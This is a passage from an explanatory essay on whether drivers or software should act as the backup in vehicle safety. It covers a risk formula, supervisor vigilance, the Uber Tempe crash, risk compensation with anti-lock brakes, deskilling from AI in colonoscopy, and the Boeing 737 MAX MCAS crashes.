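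But Lemonade based its discount on a forecast of claims, made before it had sold the product. Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data* (2026) reports that Lemonade sets its rates with models that use data from Tesla. The discount therefore adds little independent evidence to Tesla's own figures. Lemonade may also accept a low margin at first to attract customers.

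An insurer can offer a discount for miles driven with FSD on without knowing why those miles are cheaper to cover. In the invented example above, the automation prevents no crashes, yet an insurer could correctly offer 42% off every mile driven with it on. Lemonade's claims could eventually show whether its discount was the right size, but even a profitable discount would not show that FSD prevents crashes.

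### Harm, no benefit or no proof

Critics of partial automation make three claims: that it causes crashes, that it adds no safety, and that nobody has shown a safety benefit. The evidence for the third is much better than for the other two.

Partial automation can cause a crash, for example when the software makes a mistake and the driver, whose attention may have declined, fails to correct it. FSD has already been recalled for dangerous driving behavior, and when Koopman wrote in late 2025, NHTSA was investigating it again in an inquiry covering about 2.9 million vehicles. Such investigations can establish a defect, but researchers would need crash rates to show that the technology causes more crashes than it prevents. None of the studies above found a clear increase in crash rates.

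Federal crash reports don't settle this either, because they don't include the miles driven with the system on. Most of the reports on Level 2 systems involve Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Koopman says Tesla withholds more of its report data from the public than any other company.

The data are too weak to show that partial automation adds no safety. The Nissan and BMW systems date from model years 2013–19, the confidence intervals are wide, and drivers probably had the systems off most of the time. Those studies are also weak evidence about software from 2026. Tesla's figures, particularly the improvement on city streets between 2024 and 2025, are some evidence that newer systems do help.

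David Harkey, the president of IIHS, has compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. That is a reasonable way for car buyers to think about it, because they shouldn't pay for safety that nobody has demonstrated. But it overstates the evidence, because failing to find a benefit in these data is not good evidence that there is none. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, but those cars had no driver to supervise them, so the result doesn't show whether partial automation prevents crashes.

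A carmaker could settle much of this with an experiment. It could take a million owners who don't have FSD or a similar system, give it free to a randomly chosen half, and count every crash in both groups, whether or not the system was on. Drivers who used the system mostly on easy miles wouldn't bias the comparison, because each group's total would also include crashes on hard miles. If each car covered 10,000 miles in a year and had major collisions at the rate of manually driven Teslas, each group would have about 2,500, enough to detect a 10% difference.

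## Why might it matter which one is the backup?

Crash data have not shown which design is safer, but one argument favors making software the backup. The worst crashes happen when the primary and the backup fail at the same moment. Unlike people, software monitors the road as thoroughly after an uneventful hour as it did in the first minute. How much this matters depends on how well the software drives, how late it intervenes as a backup, and whether the same conditions cause both the person and the software to fail.

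### The risk of a pair

Consider any occasion on which the primary could make a dangerous error, such as approaching a slower vehicle. The chance of a crash is

R = p·q + (1 − p)·f·c

Here p is the chance that the primary errs, and q is the chance that the backup misses the error. When the primary is right, the backup intervenes anyway with probability f, and a false intervention causes a crash with probability c. The first term covers crashes that the backup fails to prevent, and the second covers crashes that it causes. The formula counts every missed error as a crash, which overstates the risk because other road users sometimes get out of the way.

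Suppose a driver errs on 1 occasion in 1,000 and software errs on 1 in 100. These rates are invented and far too high for real traffic, but lower rates would lead to the same conclusion. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that the backup is no more likely to fail when the primary fails than at other times. Then p·q is 1/1,000 × 1/100 if the driver is the primary, and 1/100 × 1/1,000 if the software is. Either way, the backup misses 10 errors per million occasions, so the order does not affect the first term.

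The second term can differ because people and software intervene falsely at different rates. It may be small. For example, if software brakes needlessly on 1 occasion in 100,000, and 1 in 100 of those stops causes a crash, needless braking adds 0.1 crashes per million occasions. Drivers who trust AEB may also become less careful, which would raise p.

The argument about order depends mainly on q. A person who misses 1 hazard in 1,000 while driving may miss far more while supervising. Software's miss rate also depends on its role. Automatic emergency braking acts late and prevents only about half of rear-end crashes, so a q of one half is more realistic for it than 1 in 100. The table shows the effect of changing these rates.

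| Primary | Backup | p | q | Missed errors per million occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Software, fixed miss rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Software | Person, fixed miss rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Software | Person whose attention lapses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| Driver | Software that acts late | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| Better software | Person whose attention lapses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |

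In the third row, software backed up by a driver does no better than the driver alone, since both make 1,000 errors per million occasions. Putting the software behind the driver halves that number, even though the software acts late. The last row reverses the ranking. If the software errs as rarely as the driver, a supervisor who misses a tenth of its errors is a safer backup than AEB that misses half of the driver's. A supervisor's lapses count against the human-backup design, but which design is safer also depends on how often the driver and the software err and how many of the driver's errors AEB misses.

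### Why supervisors miss more

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), 28 people drove a simulated car for an hour and supervised an automated one for another hour. Brain activity associated with fatigue and the share of time people had their eyes closed increased over time in both roles, but were higher overall when people supervised. The study's fatigue measures don't count missed hazards, but an earlier 40-minute comparison by Greenlee and colleagues, described in the same paper, did count them. Detection declined in both roles, but only the supervisors became worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

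Drivers watching videos of road scenes miss more hazards when hazards are rare, even in a short session. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found that this applies to very dangerous hazards as well. A driver has to respond to every vehicle that slows down ahead, while someone supervising the software has to respond only when the software doesn't, which may happen once in months.

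This means q can rise as p falls. Suppose an update cuts the software's errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the supervisor, who now has even less to do, goes from missing 1 error in 10 to missing 4 in 10. Missed errors fall from 1,000 per million occasions to 400, so software that is ten times better makes the pair only 2.5 times safer. The pair would become more dangerous only if q rose by a larger factor than p fell. That can't continue indefinitely, because q can't exceed 1. When q reaches 1, the supervisor contributes nothing, and the car is as safe as its software.

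AEB can also perform worse, for example when dirt covers a sensor, but a year without emergencies does not raise its miss rate.

### How long each backup has to act

AEB can recognize an emergency and reach full braking in less than a second. A supervisor has to notice the hazard, conclude that the software won't deal with it, and then move a foot to the brake.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this delay. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 people drove through a town at 30 mph, or kept their hands off the wheel and supervised software that steered and held that speed. In the events that required a response, pedestrians crossed in front of the car or an oncoming car turned across its path. Supervisors looked at these hazards about as early as drivers did, but braked or steered 0.6 to 1 second later.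 At 30 mph, the car travels roughly 9 to 14 m in that time.

Much of the difference came from drivers acting early. On average, they responded to a pedestrian approaching from the left about 0.6 seconds before the situation became hazardous, while supervisors responded about 0.4 seconds after. Drivers were also much more likely to react to pedestrians who walked toward the road and then stopped.

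The delay could be longer on a real road. Lee and colleagues had told the participants that the software could not respond to any hazard, and something happened about once a minute, so the participants had good reason to be ready. The delay could also be shorter, because the participants were told to keep the automation on as much as possible, which may have made them reluctant to intervene.

Supervisors in real cars have a further problem, because their software usually does respond. The woman approaching the stopped van is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). If her car can brake at 8 m/s², braking must start at least 25 m from the van. If the software normally starts braking at 60 m, she has no sign before then that anything is wrong. The car covers the next 35 m in 1.75 seconds, so if she takes 1.5 seconds to realize that it isn't slowing and to brake, she stops in time. If a glance at the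 mirror delays her by another half second, she hits the van at about 32 km/h. She could always brake before 60 m, but then she would be doing the braking herself instead of supervising the software.

AEB waits too, but it reacts so quickly that it can wait until the gap is about 30 m and still stop the car.

### When both fail together

A driver's errors and the software's are not independent if one cause can produce both. Darkness could be one such cause. In the Leeds simulator, people looked at pedestrians approaching from the left about half a second later after dark than by day, and a car's cameras need light too. Low sun can dazzle both a driver and a camera. Drivers and software can also both misjudge an object they have rarely encountered, such as an overturned truck.

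*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two recent crashes. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using Ford's BlueCruise system hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of an interstate. BlueCruise did not detect the Honda, the Ford's automatic emergency braking did not respond, and the driver was looking at the navigation display.

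Darkness probably made the Honda harder for both the driver and the software to detect. Another driver said neither its tail lights nor its hazard lights were working, Newsday reports. But that driver avoided the car, so an attentive person had a chance of doing so. The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. That failure comes from the supervisor's role rather than from darkness.

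Two pieces of software can also fail together, which matters if one is to back up the other. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. The versions run side by side, and a vote among their outputs decides the answer. The very high reliability expected of this method depends on the versions failing independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested that assumption.

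Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. They then ran all the programs on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

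Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If they had failed independently at the observed rates, this would have happened on only about 126 cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

Some students had made the same mistake in reasoning. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one program tested only whether the angle between them was zero, though it could also be 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared the common mistakes, so the mistakes didn't come from one university's teaching.

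One pair of programs shows how this affects the risk formula. In a million cases, version 25 failed on 97 and version 3 on 2,297. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on about 0.2 cases, but they failed together on 94. If version 25 is the primary, p is only 97 in a million, but q is 97%, so the backup is almost useless. If version 3 is the primary, p is 2,297 in a million and q is 4%. The product is 94 in a million both times.

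When a driver and a program tend to fail in the same situations, the pair is less safe than their separate error rates suggest. The loss of safety is the same whichever one is the backup, provided that swapping their roles doesn't change when each one fails. That condition can hold for two programs, but it doesn't hold for a person and a program, because a person who stops driving starts to miss different things.

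Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize too far from their result, since the programs were short, mostly by inexperienced programmers, and solved a single problem. The experiment showed that calculations based on independence can greatly overstate the value of extra versions, not that extra versions are useless. The question is current again because language models have made programs easy to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. If a single model writes them all, they could share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

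A driver and a radar probably share fewer causes of failure than two programs written to the same specification. Drivers often fail because they are looking at a phone or falling asleep, and neither affects the radar. This is an advantage of pairing people with machines, but a design can have it whichever one is the backup.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had equipped with experimental driving software, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel as the human backup. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and an interior camera.

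| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and an unknown object, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
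| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was moving across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

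Uber deliberately held back the brakes because it was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or very abruptly, the software did nothing for a second while it checked the hazard. After that, it braked hard only if it could still prevent the crash within those limits, and never just to soften an impact. In terms of the formula, Uber accepted more misses to lower the rate of false interventions. It relied on the operator to catch the misses, but the software didn't alert her when the one-second delay began.

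Braking at once, without waiting that second, would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. By the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 m from the woman when the software predicted the collision, and full braking could have stopped it in about 21 m, ignoring brake lag.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, so a software error at a random moment had about a one-in-three chance of starting while her eyes were off the road. Most of her glances were short enough to leave some time to respond, but the last one lasted for five of the final six seconds.

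Streetlights lit the road, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and begin to respond, so darkness doesn't explain the operator's failure. The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and rarely checked the interior video.

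The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

Volvo later simulated what its AEB would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The car would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before, slightly earlier than Uber's software predicted a collision. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

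Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also traveling at 43 to 44 mph, at or just above the 43 mph limit of the system's pedestrian function. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The AEB would probably have saved the woman's life, though nobody can be sure.

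The crash is better evidence for having a machine backup than for having a person drive. In Volvo's simulation, AEB was backing up Uber's software, and it worked because the two systems failed in different circumstances. The operator might have watched television less if she had been driving, but we can't tell from one crash how often a driver would have hit the same pedestrian.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had moved its radars to another frequency, left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, and stopped its own software from holding back emergency braking. It had also returned to two operators per car and added a camera that alerted the one behind the wheel if they looked away for several seconds.

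## Do people take less care when a machine backs them up?

People sometimes take less care when a machine backs them up, but when the machine rarely acts, the loss of care appears too small to cancel the benefit. The evidence is less reassuring for software that helps constantly. The case for making software the backup assumes that the driver's error rate is fixed. If drivers look away more often because they expect the car to brake for them, that rate rises as the software improves, and the driver and software together gain less than the software's own performance suggests.

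If a backup catches half of a driver's dangerous errors, the driver would have to make twice as many to cancel the benefit. But a much smaller increase in general carelessness could cancel the benefit of automatic emergency braking (AEB), because AEB does little to prevent most kinds of crash. Halving rear-end crashes prevents only about 4% of all the crashes a car is in, so drivers who became just over 4% more likely to crash in every other way would cancel the benefit.

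### Behavioral adaptation and risk homeostasis

Behavioral adaptation, or risk compensation, is a change in people's behavior in response to a safety measure. It may partly or completely offset the measure's intended benefit, according to *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997). Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research center, gives the example of an airbag that cuts the risk of injury in a given crash by 25%. Injuries will fall by the full 25% only if drivers don't respond by driving faster or more recklessly.

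The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis. In his view, people adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches the level they are willing to accept. A driver who gets better brakes feels safer, so they go faster or brake later until driving feels as risky as it used to. On this theory, better equipment can't reduce accidents in the long run. Only measures that lower the risk people accept, such as rewards for driving without accidents, can do that.

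Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts that people will adapt until a safety measure's benefit disappears, whereas ordinary behavioral adaptation can be any size. A lasting fall in crashes is therefore evidence against Wilde's theory, though people may still have adapted somewhat. The theory could still explain the fall if people hadn't noticed the change and so couldn't compensate for it.

### The Munich taxis

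Anti-lock brakes (ABS), which back up drivers who make the common mistake of braking too hard, provided an early test. When a wheel is about to lock, ABS releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second, so the driver can still steer.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The cabs with ABS had slightly higher crash rates, according to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia. Wilde's *Target Risk* reports that drivers with ABS also took turns more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt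 safer and overestimating how much ABS could do.

Random assignment is a strength of the experiment because it removes the differences between buyers that complicate most studies of safety features. But cab drivers can earn more by driving faster, so they have an unusually strong reason to speed up when their brakes improve. The researchers also measured driving style at least a year after the accident data ended, which makes it hard to link the two. One taxi fleet also has too few accidents to detect a modest benefit. The experiment is good evidence that some drivers adapt to ABS, but much weaker evidence that adaptation cancels its benefit exactly.

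### Anti-lock brakes in ordinary cars

Kahane and Dang's much larger study for NHTSA, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009), used American crash data from 1995 to 2007. The table gives its estimates for passenger cars with ABS compared with similar cars without it.

| Type of crash | Fatal crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 1% fewer | 6% fewer |
| At-fault crashes with other vehicles | 4% fewer | 17% fewer |
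| Running off the road | 9% more | 1% more |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 13% fewer | 8% more |

The 6% reduction in all crashes (90% confidence interval 4% to 8%) counts against risk homeostasis, because it persisted for years after drivers had a chance to adapt. On wet, snowy or icy roads, where ABS matters most, at-fault crashes with other vehicles fell by 37%.

Fatal crashes fit Wilde's theory better, since the overall change was close to zero. But some kinds of fatal crash became less common while others became more common, and it is hard to see how drivers could have balanced the two. Americans drive on the order of 100 million miles for each fatal crash, so no one can tell from experience whether their own risk of one has changed by a few percent.

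Faster or less careful driving could explain why more cars with ABS ran off the road, and NHTSA spent years looking for evidence of this. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent 12 people a car for two months, with ABS working for one month and disabled for the other. The participants thought they were testing recording equipment. They didn't drive measurably faster, follow more closely or change lanes more often with ABS. The recordings showed differences between younger and older drivers, so the method could detect some differences, but with 12 people it could easily have missed a small change.

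NHTSA also measured speeds at several roadside sites in Ohio and used license plates to look up which cars had ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster at each site, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An earlier test-track experiment by Smiley and Rochford, which Mazzae and colleagues summarize, did find adaptation. The researchers explained the benefits of ABS to 40 of their 80 participants and let 20 of them practice emergency stops with it. Those 20 drove faster than people with ordinary brakes. Most drivers never get such a lesson. In a 1998 telephone survey for NHTSA, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had ABS. But a few owners said ABS let them follow other cars more closely.

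The extra run-off-road crashes may have had other causes. In the early 1990s, many drivers didn't know how to use ABS, and some may have taken their foot off the brake when the pedal started to vibrate. Cars with ABS had 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes in those years, and the excess shrank after a publicity campaign told drivers to keep pressing the brake. ABS also lets a panicking driver steer off the road, whereas a car with locked front wheels slides straight ahead. Drivers in NHTSA's track tests sometimes steered too much, but few left the road as a result. Kahane and Dang concluded that they still had no convincing explanation.

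### Doctors after routine AI assistance

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the live video. The doctor still does the examination, so the software is a backup, but it acts far more often than AEB does.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the centers used the software on some days and not on others, as part of a randomized trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each center after the change.

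Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the software and became less motivated and focused without it. If so, randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials also did worse than usual on days without the software.

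A change in the patients could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more people from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the researchers didn't know why over a third of the patients had been referred. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before. Carelessness could explain this only if it outweighed the software's help, whereas new patients with fewer adenomas would lower the rates both with and without the software.

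The decline was also uneven. The rate fell most at the center where it had started highest, at 39.7%, as tends to happen when an unusually high rate is partly luck. About two-thirds of the shortfall came from five of the 19 doctors. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination didn't change.

In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination when software reliably handles one part. They consider this safe only if hospitals maintain doctors' unaided skills, for example by scheduling practice with the AI off. Budzyń and two coauthors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

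A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm instead of those with an adenoma, so the two countries' rates in the table aren't directly comparable.

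| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of care may fade once the help is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests they never relied on it much. A measure that ignores polyps under 5 mm could miss a decline in finding small ones. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors also allows for a true fall from 28% to about 23%. Together, the studies make a loss of care plausible but leave its size very uncertain.

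### What the crash figures already include

Researchers measured the benefits of AEB and electronic stability control in ordinary traffic, so their results include the effects of any carelessness the systems had already caused. AEB roughly halves rear-end crashes, even counting any that happen because drivers with it follow more closely or look at their phones more.

This reply is incomplete for AEB, because figures for rear-end crashes don't include other kinds of crash that carelessness might cause. Insurance claims are a better check, since they cover every kind. In HLDI's figures, Mazdas with basic AEB had fewer claims than Mazdas without it. Unless AEB buyers were safer drivers to begin with, this means that any added carelessness wasn't enough to cancel the benefit. But these figures could easily miss a rise of a percent or two in other crashes.

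Drivers also get little chance to learn to rely on a backup they rarely feel. NHTSA points out that stability control acts so discreetly that drivers are often unaware of it. Police-reported rear-end crashes in the United States happen less than once for every 100 years of a typical driver's mileage, so many people will never have AEB save them from one. Even ABS may seldom activate on dry roads. When NHTSA's researchers pushed a foam car into drivers' path on a dry track, only about a third of those with ABS braked hard enough to trigger it.

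But the test-track experiment with ABS suggests that drivers can also rely on a feature they have only heard about. A carmaker that advertises a feature as a guardian could therefore make drivers less careful, even if the feature almost never acts.

### Drivers who switch the features off

A feature that acts often can also annoy drivers into turning it off. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* reports that in early observations of Hondas at dealerships, forward collision warning was on in all but one car, while lane departure warning was on in only a third. Lane warnings sound much more often, including when a driver changes lanes without signaling.

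Drivers now accept lane features much more readily. In *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) checked nearly 2,400 vehicles from six carmakers at dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. Lane departure systems were on in 87% of them, up from 51% in a similar study in 2016. The figure ranged from 56% to 99% across carmakers. AEB was on in 93% of the 293 vehicles in which a driver could turn it off and have it stay off.

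Better design probably explains much of why fewer drivers now turn off lane departure prevention. More cars vibrate the steering wheel instead of beeping, and more put the off switch in a menu instead of on a button. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that 76% of vehicles had the steering correction on, while another 11% had only the warning on. Low use is therefore a less convincing explanation for the weak crash results of newer systems than it was for older ones.

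These observations show that drivers leave a machine backup on only if it is unobtrusive, and an unobtrusive backup is also harder to rely on. They don't show whether drivers who leave a feature on take less care.

### Rare, frequent and continuous help

When a system intervenes as rarely as automatic emergency braking, ABS or stability control, any drop in drivers' care in everyday driving appears to be at most a few percent. Researchers have had trouble detecting one outside test tracks and the Munich taxis.

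Frequent assistance could have a larger effect, ranging from none to the one-fifth decline in Poland. It can also become less useful as the day goes on. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports that doctors in Montreal using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three examinations of the day, but in 39.9% later on. Without AI, they found them in about 40% throughout the day. Tiredness from repeated alerts may have erased the software's benefit, but the doctors still did about as well as they did without it.

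Continuous control has the clearest effect on attention because it takes over the task that kept the person attentive, and even a few minutes of it can be enough. In an IIHS study, drivers using a system that steers a car into a parking space looked more at the dashboard and less at the space and the road around them. People supervising automation on longer drives lose attention in the same way on a larger scale, and there the loss raises q instead of p.

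Toyota's Guardian would fall between AEB and continuous control. If it nudged the steering several times on every trip, drivers could learn when to expect the nudges and start driving right up to that point, much as some participants in the maze experiment took riskier routes. AEB's good record would then not reliably predict how drivers behave with Guardian.

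## What happens when software overrides a person who was right?

A false intervention usually does little harm if it is brief and the person can easily undo it, but one that is strong and keeps recurring can kill. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and all 346 people on board died. Cars brake for no reason much more often, but drivers have linked few crashes to it. The chance that a false intervention causes a crash, which is c in the risk formula for a driver and backup, varies enormously between systems.

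### Why Boeing added MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) changes how the 737 MAX handles. It doesn't detect or avoid collisions. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is high, the engine housings produce extra lift that tends to raise the nose. As the aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wing loses lift, the pilot then doesn't have to pull as hard on the control column, but US rules require the pull to get heavier.

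Boeing corrected this with MCAS, software that tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to Albright (2019), a pilot who wrote a case study of the first crash, the software also spared Boeing from certifying a new type of aircraft or requiring more pilot training. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted, so a person was always flying when it acted.

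In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by only about 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, as in a tight turn at high speed. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the MAX needed MCAS at lower speeds too. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, because a slow aircraft can approach a stall without a high g-force. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Without the g-force condition, a false reading from that sensor was enough to trigger MCAS.

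Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, examined that assumption in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash. Boeing had followed US guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 0.8 degrees before a pilot responded in three seconds, and almost the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took nine. Boeing also didn't consider what would happen if a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly.

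Pilots could not prepare for any of this because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals, with the approval of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing had argued that pilots were very unlikely to encounter MCAS in normal flight.

### The struggle for control on Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had just installed it as a replacement, and nobody had noticed that it was miscalibrated. From takeoff, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down.

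The captain could interrupt MCAS and move the stabilizer back with a switch on the control column. But five seconds after the captain released the switch, MCAS started again, because the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. Pulling back on the column stopped other automatic movements of the stabilizer, but Boeing had disabled that cutoff for MCAS.

In this cycle, a pilot who only partly corrected each activation could still lose control. Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees toward nose-down, and the pilot moves it back 1.5 degrees. After four rounds it is 4 degrees further nose-down than at the start, and the pilot has to pull much harder to keep the aircraft level. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft roughly level. The first officer then took over and made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff,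 killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft the night before with the same faulty sensor. They didn't know about MCAS either, but with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they turned off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutoff switches, adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed safely. KNKT found that they left important details out of the written defect report. Nobody fixed the fault before the next flight.

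Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. Just after takeoff, its left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings. The NTSB concluded that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird, while Ethiopia's investigators blamed the aircraft's electrical system. Either way, one bad sensor again caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

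By then MCAS was no longer secret. The NTSB points out that four months earlier, Boeing had sent information about it to every airline flying the MAX. The Ethiopian pilots turned off the stabilizer motor after MCAS had activated twice, but the stabilizer was already tilted well toward nose-down. They had also left the engines near takeoff power, and at that speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that they couldn't turn the stabilizer by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on so they could move the stabilizer with it. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

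On earlier 737s, pilots could use one of the two switches to stop automatic stabilizer movements and still control the stabilizer electrically. On the MAX, either switch shut off both the automatic movements and the pilots' electric control. Pilots therefore couldn't stop MCAS from acting again without losing the easiest way to reverse what it had already done.

People still disagree about how responsible the pilots were. Flightradar24 reports that the American and French accident investigators took the unusual step of publishing their own comments on Ethiopia's report, which had named only MCAS as the probable cause. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* criticizes the report on similar grounds. Better flying might have saved both aircraft, as it did the night before the Lion Air crash. But Boeing's design was safe only if ordinary crews could identify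 the problem within seconds amid several misleading alarms, which two of the three crews who faced it could not do.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree substantially. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that pilots can't hold the nose up with the control column. Boeing also described MCAS in the manuals, and the FAA required pilots to train for it in a simulator.

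### A known system with bad data: Qantas 72

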